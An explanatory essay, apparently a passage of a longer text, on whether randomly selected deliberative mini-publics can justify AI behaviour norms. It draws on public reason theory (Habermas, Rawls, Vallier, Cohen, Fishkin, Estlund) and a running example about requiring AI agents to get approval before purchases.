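# Deliberative mini-publics and informed public opinion as a basis for AI norms

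## What is a mini-public, and why use one to decide how AI should behave?

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely at random, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Public authorities have convened such groups since the 1980s, on questions as different as abortion and urban planning. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that favors the method, cites an OECD count of 733 between 1986 and October 2023. More recently, researchers and AI developers have taken up the idea that such groups could help decide how AI systems should behave. The idea has roots in public reason theory, the view in political philosophy that shared rules must be justifiable to the people who live under them.

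### AI norms and the people who write them

An AI norm is a rule or principle for how an AI system should behave, such as a clause in the constitution Anthropic publishes for its model Claude or the Model Spec OpenAI publishes for the models behind ChatGPT. "Constitution" and "model spec" mean much the same thing. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines an AI constitution as, at a minimum, a description of the values and behavior its makers intend for an AI system, and thinks nothing should depend on the word. A developer can give such a document to a model as instructions, but Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, considers its use in creating and grading training data more important.

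In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. OpenAI's Model Spec has guidance on controlling side effects when a model acts in the world and has to fill in details by itself. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the model has to balance finishing the task quickly against considerations such as minimizing irreversible actions and reducing bad surprises. That October, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model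 Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

Company staff do most of the writing. Anthropic's constitution lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by three colleagues, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and it acknowledges outside reviewers. At OpenAI, any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final wording. OpenAI credits many changes to public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and efforts to collect what it calls democratic inputs, but outsiders do not have a vote. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's own account, in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users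 direct the model within them.

Suppose a developer is considering the clause "an AI agent must get the user's approval before it completes a purchase." An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes one such product, always-on agents that each have their own computer, work across the apps a user connects, and act alone only within limits the user sets. Many people would welcome the clause, such as anyone whose agent has booked the wrong flight. But someone who uses an agent to catch discounted concert tickets will lose them while the approval request sits unread. A person with limited use of their hands may have started using an agent specifically to avoid confirmation screens.

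The existing clauses do not settle the matter either. A purchase can be hard to undo, which favors asking first, but the money is the user's own, and a user who has said "just buy it" has made a decision that was theirs to make. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can, and much depends on which kind the purchase clause would be. If it were a default, its opponents could turn it off by changing one setting, but a hard rule would also govern people who have considered it and do not want it, and they could fairly ask why they should accept it.

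### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gives a well-known answer to the question of who should choose such rules. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative part, which values to encode. He argues that letting the machine learn values from human behavior does not avoid the normative part, because somebody still has to decide whose behavior it learns from and whether to leave out people who are clearly unethical. A record of what people do and believe also cannot by itself establish what an AI system ought to do, since people could be mistaken.

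Gabriel thinks the central challenge is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and fair processes for identifying those principles. He thinks a developer who instead tries to work out the correct moral theory and build it in has mistaken the task, because people hold widely different moral beliefs and some might impose theirs on the rest. For the purchase clause, the developer would look for a rule that people could all regard as fair even if they disagree about whether personal freedom matters more than protection from costly mistakes.

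Someone confident of a moral theory may object that fairness is a moral value too, so putting it first already takes a side. That seems right, though it imposes less than enforcing a whole theory would. The argument doesn't settle which procedure is fair, but it does explain why a developer might look for one outside the company. The phrase "on reflection" also rules out simply counting people's first answers.

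### Public justification and idealization

Public justification is the requirement that each person subject to a shared rule has sufficient reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* bases this requirement on the idea that people are free and equal, so nobody is naturally under anyone else's authority. Whoever imposes a rule on such people owes them a justification that they could accept. According to the companion entry, *Public Justification*, a coercive law is justified to the public exactly when every member has a sufficient reason to endorse it. A person has a sufficient reason when considerations they have grounds to accept favor the law and none defeat it.

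The subscript i means that the test applies to each individual rather than to a majority or an average. It also allows people's reasons to differ. One person may have reason to accept the purchase clause because she worries about accidental spending, and a shopkeeper because he is tired of processing refunds. Some theorists think this is enough, but most want reasons that everyone can share, or at least assess by common standards. Here they might cite each person's interest in controlling their own money.

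Philosophers devised the principle for states, whereas a software company's customers can leave. On a strict reading, then, the purchase clause needs no public justification. Several theorists read the principle more broadly. Gerald Gaus and Chad Van Schoelandt apply it to moral demands that nobody backs with force, and others extend the idea of coercion to include pressure from social structures. The broader reading fits AI norms better when users have fewer real alternatives. It fits even better for people who never chose the product, such as the shopkeeper whose customers now send AI agents. A further complication is that theorists usually take the public to be the members of one country, while a single model specification may apply in many countries.

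On the simplest view, whether a person "has" a reason depends on what they think now. Suppose a survey respondent rejects the purchase clause because he believes that approval means typing in his card number every time, when in fact it takes one tap. His "no" is sincere, but it depends on an error, so it would be odd to drop the rule because of it. A "yes" can also depend on an error, as when someone wrongly believes the clause will stop thieves from using a stolen card. Gaus adds cases in which people withhold assent out of "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion". A theory that goes by actual opinion would also be hard to apply, since it would require asking everyone before adopting any rule.

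For these reasons, nearly all public reason theorists idealize, which means they count the reasons people would recognize under improved conditions instead of their present opinions. In the survey example, the theorist corrects the mistake about card numbers and asks what the respondent would say then.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two serious problems with asking what people would accept if they had all the facts and flawless logic. Such reasoners might agree with one another more often, which would make rules easier to justify. But perfect rationality may not even be a coherent notion for finite creatures, who could never put all their beliefs and values in order in the time they have. The perfected person may also be so different from the original that the original has no reason to care what the perfected one recommends. Suppose we told the concert-goer that she would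 welcome the purchase clause if she knew every fact about every transaction her agent will ever make. She could not check this, and it is hard to see why it should persuade her.

Moderate idealization falls between these two. It allows only improvements a real person could make, such as having adequate information and reflecting for a reasonable amount of time. Kevin Vallier has worked out one version in detail. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes it, his idealized people rarely find the best possible option, and they draw conclusions they may later have to withdraw. They have the information that bears on their own projects and goals, allowing for the time and effort needed to collect and digest it. For the purchase clause, that might mean learning how often agents buy the wrong thing and how refunds work, hearing from someone the rule would hamper, and taking a few days to think.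 A person could actually do this, though the standard is vague, since "adequate" could mean an hour's reading or a month's.

### How a deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly work

One of the two mini-public formats that matter most here is the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. A random sample of people complete a survey, receive a briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then complete the survey again. The poll reports their opinions and does not require a joint verdict.

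The organizers first survey a random sample of the population, before anyone in it has had reason to study the subject. One question might ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they favor requiring approval for every purchase an AI agent makes. The organizers then invite the same people, by letter or phone, to an event that typically lasts a weekend and is sometimes held online, and usually offer to pay them for their time. Those who accept receive briefing materials (background documents or videos with the arguments for and against each option). An advisory group whose members disagree with one another has usually checked these materials for balance.

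At the event, the organizers randomly assign participants to small groups. A moderator keeps each group's discussion going without offering opinions. Each group agrees on questions for experts from opposing sides, who answer them in a session with all the participants. After a few rounds, everyone privately fills in the original questionnaire again. The organizers publish both sets of answers. The second set records the participants' considered opinions, meaning the opinions they hold after learning about the issue and discussing it. Some organizers also survey a comparison group that did not attend, to check whether opinions were changing anyway.

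A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and votes on joint recommendations. Smaller versions have names such as citizens' jury or citizens' panel. A government or other body commissions the assembly and sets its question. The organizers then typically send letters to thousands of randomly chosen households. People who are willing to serve reply with a few details about themselves. The organizers then hold a second lottery among them, called stratified random selection, to pick a panel, often of around a hundred, that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region.

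Members spend the first meetings learning about the issue from specialists, campaigners and people it affects, and they can often ask to hear from others. They then weigh the options in small groups with facilitators and draft recommendations, which the groups exchange for comment and revision. Finally, they vote on each recommendation and deliver a report to the body that commissioned the mini-public. That body may have promised to reply publicly, but it has seldom promised to adopt the recommendations.

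An assembly can rewrite the purchase clause. Its members might vote that an agent should ask only above a sum the user has chosen. Participants in a deliberative poll can choose such a compromise only if the organizers thought of it beforehand. But DemocracyNext describes the purpose of an assembly as finding common ground, and members seeking it may let an objection drop. Poll participants answer a private questionnaire, so those who still object have no reason to hide it.

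### The proposal

Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation must actually happen, as Jürgen Habermas holds, or can remain a thought experiment, as it largely does for John Rawls. Either way, a weekend of balanced briefing and discussion looks much like moderate idealization carried out with real people. This resemblance is the basis for proposing that a mini-public can create some of the idealizing conditions in practice, so its output may show what people would accept if they were informed.

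1. An AI norm is justified only if each person it applies to has sufficient reason to accept it.
2. The reasons that count are the ones a person would recognize with adequate information and a reasonable amount of reflection.
3. A mini-public puts real people in roughly that position.
4. Since a lottery picked those people, their considered opinions indicate what the wider public, the people to whom the norm applies and who did not sit on the panel, would think in the same position.
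5. So if the panel accepts a norm, the wider public probably has sufficient reason to accept it too.

A mini-public lets a developer ask informed people about a question such as purchase approvals. Without one, the developer has to guess what informed users would say, and people who guess tend to assume that users share their own opinions. Panelists can give an answer that nobody at the company expected.

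The step from what a panel accepts to what each person has reason to accept is weak, because panels are rarely unanimous. Suppose 80 of 100 members end up favoring the purchase clause. The other 20 read the same briefing, questioned the same experts and took part in the same discussions, so the developer cannot easily attribute their refusal to ignorance.

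## Must people actually deliberate, or is it enough that they would agree?

In March 1995 the *Journal of Philosophy* published Jürgen Habermas's critique of John Rawls's political theory, followed by Rawls's reply. Both philosophers thought that people with different religions and moral outlooks need principles they can justify to one another, and that justification depends on what people could accept under good conditions. They disagreed about how much of the work of justifying these principles a philosopher can do before people meet to discuss them.

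A developer considering the purchase clause faces the same question on a smaller scale. If it is enough that informed people would agree, the staff could in principle justify the clause by their own reasoning, and a panel would only help them check that reasoning. If people have to reach the agreement themselves, the staff cannot justify the clause alone, however well they reason.

### Habermas's discourse principle

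According to Habermas's discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone it concerns could accept it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people give and answer reasons about what to do. Acceptance here means being convinced. Two people who haggle over a car and settle on a price each have a private motive to sign, but neither has to think the price is right. If the concert-goer agreed to the purchase clause because the developer offered her a free month's subscription, her agreement would be a bargain of this kind and would not count.

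(D) gives a condition that valid norms must meet but no method of arguing for them. For moral norms, Habermas adds a principle of universalization, (U). Under (U), a norm is valid when all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that everyone's following it would have for each person's interests and values. To apply (U) to the purchase clause, people would have to work out what happens when every agent stops to ask. There would be fewer wrong flights and refunds, but also more missed tickets, more screens for the person who has trouble tapping them, and more shoppers who abandon an order halfway. Participants would then have to consider these effects from the position of each person who bears them, and every participant would have to find the result acceptable.

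Habermas thinks that anyone who argues sincerely already presupposes that nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, that everyone has an equal chance to contribute, that participants mean what they say, and that they accept or reject claims only because of the better argument.

Someone could try to run this test alone. Habermas thinks Kant's moral theory invites this, because it has each person ask, from their own point of view, whether everybody could will a rule. That would work only if everyone saw the world the same way. A designer may sincerely consider the user with limited use of their hands and conclude that one tap is a trivial burden. The user might answer that the tap itself is the burden, or that "friction" is a poor word for having to call someone over to finish a purchase. Habermas wants participants to be able to criticize the terms in which others describe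 their needs, and a designer who only imagines the user will rarely think of those criticisms.

Habermas also thinks agreement plays a different role in ethics than in science. If researchers agree after careful argument that a drug works, their agreement is evidence that it does, but the drug's effects don't depend on it. In ethics, he thinks, people's agreement in discourse that a norm deserves recognition helps make the norm valid. An accurate election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, and if Habermas is right, even an excellent prediction of what people would conclude can't replace their concluding it.

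### His objection to Rawls

Rawls proposed a thought experiment called the original position, in which imaginary parties choose basic principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know the class, talents, religion or aims of the citizens they represent. Each party tries to do well for its own citizens, but because it cannot tell who they are, it has to choose principles that anyone could accept. Rawls designed this for the basic institutions of a society and would not have used it to write a rule about online shopping, but the idea is easy to transfer. People would choose a purchase rule without knowing whether they will be the traveler with the wrong flight, the concert-goer or the shopkeeper.

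Habermas objects that the veil produces impartiality by removing information, whereas he wants people to become impartial by taking in more of one another's perspectives. The theorist must decide what the veil hides. It has to hide everything that could bias the parties, but nothing that free and equal citizens might later need. Habermas thinks the theorist can be sure of this only by anticipating much of the information he has taken away. In the shopping example, whoever sets up the thought experiment decides whether the parties know that some people struggle with confirmation screens, and if this doesn't occur to him, no party will mention it.

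Habermas also argues that Rawls's theory settles the principles real citizens will live under before the veil of ignorance is lifted. Citizens can apply and preserve those principles, but Habermas doubts they could regard their constitution as an unfinished project of their own. He wants philosophers to describe a fair procedure for discussion and leave the substantive questions to the participants. Philosophers may join the debate, but without an expert's authority.

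Habermas also suspected Rawls of confusing acceptability with acceptance. Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for reasons within their own outlook. Habermas asked whether this consensus would show that the principles are correct or merely that a society built on them would be stable, since people can stably accept a bad rule.

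### Rawls's reply

In his reply, Rawls distinguished three kinds of justification. A political conception has *pro tanto* justification (Latin for "to that extent") when it gives reasonable answers to the main political questions using only political values, such as liberty and equal opportunity. This justification is provisional because a citizen's wider beliefs might still outweigh it. Each citizen carries out full justification herself, by fitting the conception into her own religious or philosophical outlook and deciding how political values rank against everything else she believes. Public justification occurs when all the reasonable members of a society have done this with the same conception, and each takes account of the fact that the others have. By "reasonable" Rawls means willing to offer and keep fair terms of cooperation, and aware that sincere people will disagree about deep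 questions. Citizens do not examine one another's religious or philosophical grounds at this point, and for public purposes it matters only that the reasonable outlooks all support the conception.

For the purchase clause, the pro tanto stage would involve weighing control over one's own money, protection from costly errors and equal access for disabled users. A man who regards debt as sinful might then find that his faith also supports the clause. A woman who believes adults should bear the consequences of their own choices might find that this belief counts against it. The developer's staff can weigh the shared values on everyone's behalf, but only the woman can say how much her objection matters to her.

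Rawls also denied that the theorist settles things in advance. He described the original position as a device for organizing an argument addressed to citizens. Any of them can check the steps and reject a conclusion that conflicts with convictions they still hold after reflection, and a philosopher has no more authority than anyone else. He added that Habermas's procedure has moral content of its own because it requires equal opportunity to speak and freedom from coercion. In his view, a procedure that tended to produce unjust results would also lose its claim to be fair.

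Rawls seems right about this last point. Before a panel on the purchase clause can meet, an organizer has to decide who may attend and how long each person may speak. The organizer cannot leave those decisions to the participants, because there are no participants until someone has made them.

Three years later, Rawls wrote to his editor that he would now revise the reply, but felt obliged to leave it untouched out of deference to Habermas. The letter is printed in his *Political Liberalism* (2005). He thought his best statement on public reason was a 1997 essay, reprinted in the same volume. The essay describes reasoning that one person can do alone. Citizens who hold no office are to think of themselves "as if they were legislators" and ask which laws it would be most reasonable to enact. Their supporting reasons must satisfy a criterion of reciprocity, which roughly requires citizens to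 think it reasonable for others to accept the proposal as free and equal citizens.

Actual discussion still has a place in Rawls's picture of democracy. Weithman (2025) explains in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* that a Rawlsian democracy bases its decisions on sincere exchanges of reasons in the "public political forum", which consists of what judges, officials and candidates for office say. Citizens elsewhere should reason as though they were in the forum. A panel hosted by an AI company would presumably belong to what Rawls calls the background culture, along with churches, universities and newspapers. Public reason does not restrict discussion there, so a panelist could argue about the purchase clause from scripture.

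Scholars disagree about how hypothetical Rawls's view is. Forst, in an essay titled *Political Liberalism*, takes Rawls's conception of justice to rest on ideas of practical reason alone, and to determine which religious and philosophical outlooks count as reasonable. Yalcin (2015), in *A defence of public reason*, holds that no actual consensus, however wide, fixes the content of public reason. But Besch, in *Patterns of Justification*, argues that public justification, in one of its roles, gives actual reasonable citizens a full say. *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* also finds more dialogue in Rawls than most readers do, and treats moral justification as a social activity in which people share information. If Besch is right, a Rawlsian could not dismiss a reasonable person's refusal just because an imaginary person would have agreed.

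### Both philosophers idealize

Habermas, like Rawls, appeals to hypothetical agreement, since (D) concerns what people *could* accept in discourse. Habermas accepts that no actual meeting has ever included everyone with something relevant to say, given them equal opportunities to contribute and kept out all pressure. On his account, to claim that a statement is true is to commit oneself to defending it against all future objections, in an argument that could continue indefinitely. People who have followed a good procedure can presume that their result is valid until somebody produces a better argument.

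Rawls calls a political conviction objective if reasonable people who are sufficiently intelligent and conscientious would eventually endorse it, provided they knew the relevant facts and had surveyed the relevant grounds in conditions favorable to reflection. Habermas quotes this passage in his critique and infers that for Rawls, too, the public use of reason is the final court of appeal.

Rawls and Habermas both appeal to what people would accept under improved conditions, but they disagree about who should carry out this test. Rawls thinks any citizen can do it, and can correct a philosopher who has done it badly. Habermas thinks the people concerned have to do it together.

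This leaves Habermas with a difficulty whenever a real discussion falls short. Suppose a panel endorses the purchase clause at a meeting where the user with limited use of their hands never got to speak. A Habermasian will call the endorsement defective because that user's objection might have changed it. But this critic is guessing, alone, about a conversation that never took place. Habermas could fairly answer that the critic has only raised an objection, which the others must now discuss. Still, the developer has to ship some version of the agent in the meantime, and choosing one will involve guessing how that discussion would go.

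### Vallier's separation argument and Kugelberg's reply

Kevin Vallier, the theorist of moderate idealization, separates public justification from public deliberation more sharply than Rawls does. In *Public justification versus public deliberation*, Vallier (2015) argues that public reason theorists have tied the two together too closely. Public justification depends on the reasons people have, and they can have those reasons without deliberating. For example, nearly everyone has sufficient reason to accept a law that requires cars to have working brakes, even people who have never thought about it. A long and courteous discussion can also end in a rule that some of the participants have good reason to reject.

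Vallier therefore places the duty on people with a substantial impact on the use of coercive power, chiefly political officials. They must advance proposals that each person has sufficient reason to accept, though people's reasons may differ. He calls this the Principle of Convergent Restraint and applies it to legislators. The ideal of public justification does not restrain how citizens deliberate. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a legislator is an employee who approves the wording of the model specification. That employee would have to ask whether the concert-goer has sufficient reason to accept the purchase clause, but the concert-goer would not have to attend any deliberation.

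Henrik Kugelberg (2022), in a reply also titled *Public Justification Versus Public Deliberation*, argues that public justification and public deliberation support each other because citizens' deliberation can improve what officials do. He cites research on, among other things, how public opinion constrains the US Supreme Court and whether it affects political speech. Evidence that officials respond to public opinion supports only part of his argument, which also requires that discussion improve public opinion, since officials could respond just as faithfully to prejudice.

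Even if it does, deliberation is useful here as a means. Vallier can agree that officials who listen to thoughtful citizens propose better laws, and still maintain that a law is justified by the reasons people have to accept it. The same law would be just as well justified if an official had hit on it by luck. Kugelberg's argument gives officials a strong practical reason to care whether citizens deliberate, but it does not make deliberation part of justification itself.

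Public feedback on OpenAI's Model Spec already has something like the influence Kugelberg describes. If users argue online about missed tickets and wrong flights, OpenAI staff may read the thread and revise the relevant clause. The pressure is weaker than in politics because voters can remove a legislator, while a dissatisfied user can usually do no more than cancel a subscription.

### What each view asks of a panel

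For Vallier, and for Rawlsians who rely on hypothetical agreement, a panel is at most evidence of what people have reason to accept. A single comment might then matter more than the vote. Suppose the panel backs the purchase clause by 80 to 20, and one of the 20 explains that her agent reorders her medication at night, when she is asleep and cannot approve it. If the staff had never thought of this, they may learn from her comment that people in her position lack sufficient reason to accept the clause as written, and the 80 votes in favor would not change that. The staff could also look for evidence in interviews, complaints or records of how often users switch off confirmations. If these sources turned out to be more informative than a panel, this view would not require the staff to hold one.

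A Habermasian could not make that substitution. Usage records can inform a discussion, but they do not show what anyone accepted or rejected after deliberating. On this view the panel is only part of a discussion that should include everyone affected, among them the shopkeeper and users in other countries. A lottery gives people an equal chance of being invited, but those who are not picked have no chance to speak. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who works in this tradition, objects that mini-publics ask everyone else to defer blindly to the few who took part. A developer who took the Habermasian view seriously would publish the panel's arguments, invite replies and reopen the clause when somebody raised a new objection. The developer would also have some reason to make the clause a default instead of a hard rule, since most users had no say in it. The clause would always be provisional, because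 a worldwide discussion of one software setting is not going to happen.

In *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, Pettit (2024) describes another use for real discussion, one that doesn't require agreement on the outcome. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. They may disagree about whether the tallest person should go in front, but they all treat height, strength and experience as relevant. By arguing, they build up a stock of considerations that anyone can use to justify what the group does, even if they need a vote to decide. Bargaining would undermine this, because a tall man who refuses to help unless he gets the front position, for the glory, is making a demand instead of offering the others a reason.

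A panel that splits over the purchase clause might still agree that the size of a purchase, the ease of reversing it and the needs of disabled users are relevant, and that the developer's commission on each sale is not. The developer would then know which considerations it had to use to defend its decision, including to the 20 who voted no. Pettit thinks people set such standards when they deliberate in their own names, as participants in a deliberative poll do throughout. But he means the standards of a whole society, and a hundred people who meet for a weekend set standards only for themselves unless their arguments reach the wider public.

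## Which idealizing conditions can a panel create, and which can it not?

A panel's verdict counts for more if the panelists reached it under good conditions. This holds whether the verdict is evidence of what people have reason to accept or, on Habermas's view, part of the discussion that makes a norm valid. Two especially influential lists of such conditions come from a philosopher describing an ideal and from the inventor of the deliberative poll.

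### Cohen's list and Fishkin's list

*Deliberación y legitimidad democrática*, the Spanish version of an essay by Joshua Cohen (1989), describes an ideal procedure that is free, reasoned, equal and aimed at consensus. Participants are free when they feel bound only by the results and preconditions of their own deliberation, and expect to be able to act on what they decide. They must give reasons for their proposals, and those reasons, not anyone's power, determine which proposals succeed. Participants are formally equal when the same rules apply to everyone and anyone can add to the agenda. They are substantively equal when wealth and power outside the room don't affect anyone's chance to contribute. They look for reasons that persuade all of them, but Cohen admits that they may not find any, even in ideal conditions, and in that case they vote.

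James Fishkin's criteria are easier to measure, since a discussion can meet each of them to a greater or lesser extent:

- Information: participants have reasonably accurate information that they consider relevant.
- Substantive balance: people with other perspectives answer the arguments that each side offers.
- Diversity: the participants hold the main positions found in the wider public.
- Conscientiousness: they sincerely weigh the merits of the arguments.
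- Equal consideration: they judge an argument on its merits, whoever offers it.

The two lists largely overlap but differ on consensus. Fishkin, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, does not seek consensus, because he thinks it pressures members to go along with the crowd. His private questionnaires have a drawback by Cohen's standard, because nobody has to defend a private answer. A panelist who is just tired of hearing about other people's difficulties can support the purchase clause and never say why. An organizer can't fully protect panelists from social pressure and also make them answer for their reasons.

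### The devices and their limits

| Condition | Device | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Briefing, videos, questions to experts | Facts that nobody has, and questions that nobody thinks to ask |
| Substantive balance | Advisers and experts from opposing sides | Objections that neither side has heard of |
| Diversity | Lottery, quotas, payment | Small minorities may have one member on the panel, or none |
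| Conscientiousness | Time set aside, a real chance to be heard | Organizers cannot observe sincerity |
| Equal voice and consideration | Small groups, trained moderators | Listeners still defer to confident or high-status speakers |
| Reason-giving | Moderators who ask why, written recommendations | A private ballot needs no reason |
| Freedom | Open agenda, promise of a public reply | The commissioning body chooses the question and keeps the decision |
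| Search for agreement | Exchange of drafts between groups | Members may agree because they are tired or outnumbered |

Information is probably the easiest of these conditions to improve. Fishkin recommends video versions of the briefing materials for people who read with difficulty, and sessions with experts because no document can anticipate every concern. He does not want to turn participants into specialists. He thinks the public's advice is useful because policies involve trade-offs between things people value. Sometimes the experts do not know the answers either. In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government sponsored a deliberative poll on energy, and participants had to choose among plans while the risks of nuclear power remained in dispute. A panel on shopping agents would have a similar problem, because nobody knows what people will be buying through them in five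 years.

How balanced a panel's briefing is depends on who oversees it. An advisory board with a consumer advocate and a retailer may produce a briefing that both consider fair, yet neither may have met anyone whose AI agent reorders their medication while they sleep. A partial remedy, listed in the OECD's table of good-practice principles, is to let any organization or informal group submit evidence.

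Payment helps people who would otherwise lose a day's wages, and quotas keep the panel from consisting mainly of retired graduates. The section "Who takes part, and how far do they resemble everyone else?" discusses how well this works in practice. Chance also limits diversity, even when selection is perfectly random. If 2 percent of users have trouble tapping a confirmation screen, a random panel of 100 will include two of them on average, but about 13 percent of the time it will include none. A citizens' jury of 25 will include none about 60 percent of the time. If the panel of 100 splits into ten groups, two such members can be present in at most two of them. Fishkin argues for large samples so that organizers can check how representative the participants are and whether their changes of opinion exceed chance. A large sample also makes it more likely that at least one participant has the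 problem under discussion.

A panel's small size encourages conscientiousness. Political scientists call most voters "rationally ignorant", meaning that it makes little sense to study an issue when one's vote is among millions. Someone in a group of twelve has more reason to pay attention. Moderators can also stop a talkative member from dominating and invite a quiet one to speak, but they cannot make the others listen to a hesitant speaker as they would to a trial lawyer.

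Freedom seems the hardest of Cohen's conditions for a company's panel to meet, because only the company can act on the panel's decision. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Crooked Timber, 2009) reproduces a passage in which Cohen doubts that parties will accept the discipline of joint reasoning if they can easily leave. His example is a firm that can move its investments elsewhere at almost no cost, and so has little reason to deliberate seriously with workers about labor standards. An AI developer that has promised only to reply to a panel is in much the same position. It could change that by committing in advance to adopt certain kinds of recommendations.

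### What no device secures

Even if twelve people share eight hours of discussion equally, each can speak for at most forty minutes. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, considers it hopeless for real deliberation to closely resemble the ideal, partly because it cannot give everyone equal time, let alone unlimited time. He adds that people's rational capacities will also fall short.

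One such capacity is keeping one's beliefs consistent. A panelist might favor a hard rule on purchases and also believe that adults may waive any safeguard on their own money. She may never notice the conflict unless another member points it out. The panel can also contradict itself when every member is consistent. Estlund illustrates this kind of problem with a university committee voting on tenure, and it also applies to the purchase clause. Suppose 90 panelists agree that the clause is worth having if and only if costly mistakes are common and approval is easy for everyone. Thirty believe both things and support the clause. Thirty believe only that mistakes are common, and thirty believe only that approval is easy, so these sixty oppose it. Each premise then has the support of 60 panelists, but 60 reject the conclusion that follows from them. Estlund does not think this is a serious problem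 for voting, since a method of decision can be reliable without expressing the judgment of a single mind. But the panel's answers will confuse a developer who reads them as one person's reasoning.

Bias is more serious if panelists share it. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 people who each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. With a 40 percent chance each, it is right only about 2 percent of the time. Estlund points out that people with systematic prejudices can easily do worse than a coin toss. If nearly everyone on the panel underestimates how tiring small physical tasks can be, adding panelists won't help.

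Goodwill is hard to create for a similar reason. A moderator can forbid insults, but a panelist who politely hears out the concert-goer may still think that anyone so careless with money deserves no consideration. Organizers also can't bring in everyone the clause affects, however large their budget. Estlund's description of the ideal allows proxies for absent people, so an advocate could speak for shopkeepers abroad, but organizers would have to know which absent people needed one.

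How much these shortfalls matter depends on how much idealization the theory requires. A moderately idealizing theory does not require unlimited time or perfect consistency. Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, gives a reason not to require full information either. Real discussions never have it, so if correct decisions required it, it would be unclear what real discussion contributes. Saward (2000), in *Less than meets the eye*, objects that judging how close to the ideal is close enough is subjective, with no settled answer about how many degrees of closeness to recognize or who should decide.

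### Idealizing each person and idealizing a sample

Public reason theorists idealize every person to whom a rule applies. Even a panel that met every condition would improve conditions only for its few members, and their views would serve as a basis for inferring what everyone else would think under the same conditions.

A group can be well informed without being representative. Fishkin reports that students in the physicist Saul Perlmutter's large class at Berkeley held a version of a deliberative poll on gene drives, which are engineered genetic changes that spread through a wild population. The students had detailed arguments on both sides, such as that eliminating mosquitoes could prevent a great deal of disease but would also remove a source of food for other species. They could also question a balanced panel of distinguished scientists. Fishkin calls the exercise exemplary except that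 the participants were Berkeley students instead of a random sample. Their answers may be a good guide to what those students had reason to think, but they are a poor guide to what a malaria patient or a farmer would conclude.

A random sample fixes this for percentages but not for individuals. If 80 members of a randomly chosen panel of 100 support the purchase clause after deliberating, sampling statistics suggest that between about 71 and 87 percent of the public would support it under the same conditions. This estimate doesn't identify the people who would refuse. Even if all 100 members supported the clause, up to about 3 percent of the public might still refuse, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a product with 100 million users, that is up to about three million people, and a strict reading of public justification counts each of them separately.

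A panel also gives everyone the same briefing, whereas Vallier's version of moderate idealization gives each person the information that bears on her own projects. The woman who reorders medication at night would want to know whether a pharmacy order counts as a purchase, and the shopkeeper would want to know how many customers abandon an order at the approval screen. A general briefing may answer neither question, and the panelists who resemble these people may not think to ask.

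### Estlund's doubt about imitating the ideal

Cohen thought that real institutions should "mirror, so far as possible" the ideal procedure. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, disagrees, at least about most of public life. Strict equality of access would count against a man who owns a small press and publishes his friends' poems, since most poets have no press. But Estlund does not think the world would be better without those books.

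Estlund's main argument concerns how to respond once someone has already departed from the ideal. Suppose rich farming interests use campaign money to win support for subsidies in a legislature. If opponents respond only with calm arguments, as they would in the ideal, the money may decide the matter. A loud protest outside the building would make the exchange even less like the ideal, but it might bring the result closer to the one an ideal discussion would have produced. Estlund calls this a countervailing deviation. He compares it to answering a gun with a gun, which may reduce the influence of the original threat but does not restore a discussion in which only reasons count.

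Estlund makes an exception for formal settings such as the New England town meeting, where he thinks participants should stay close to ideal standards of behavior. Such meetings have clear boundaries and take up a small part of life. Others can see who misbehaves, and people who find the rules too confining can protest elsewhere. A mini-public has most of these features, so his argument is not an objection to holding one or having moderators keep order.

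It does suggest that the organizers should aim for the result an ideal discussion would have reached, even if the panel then looks less like an ideal discussion. If they expect confident frequent shoppers to dominate, they could give disabled users extra time to speak or let them meet beforehand to prepare their case. This would breach Cohen's formal equality, which forbids rules that distinguish between individuals, but it might offset an inequality that the moderators could not remove. The danger is that an organizer who is allowed to depart from equal treatment to correct the outcome could also do so to get the outcome the company wants.

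### The problem of second best

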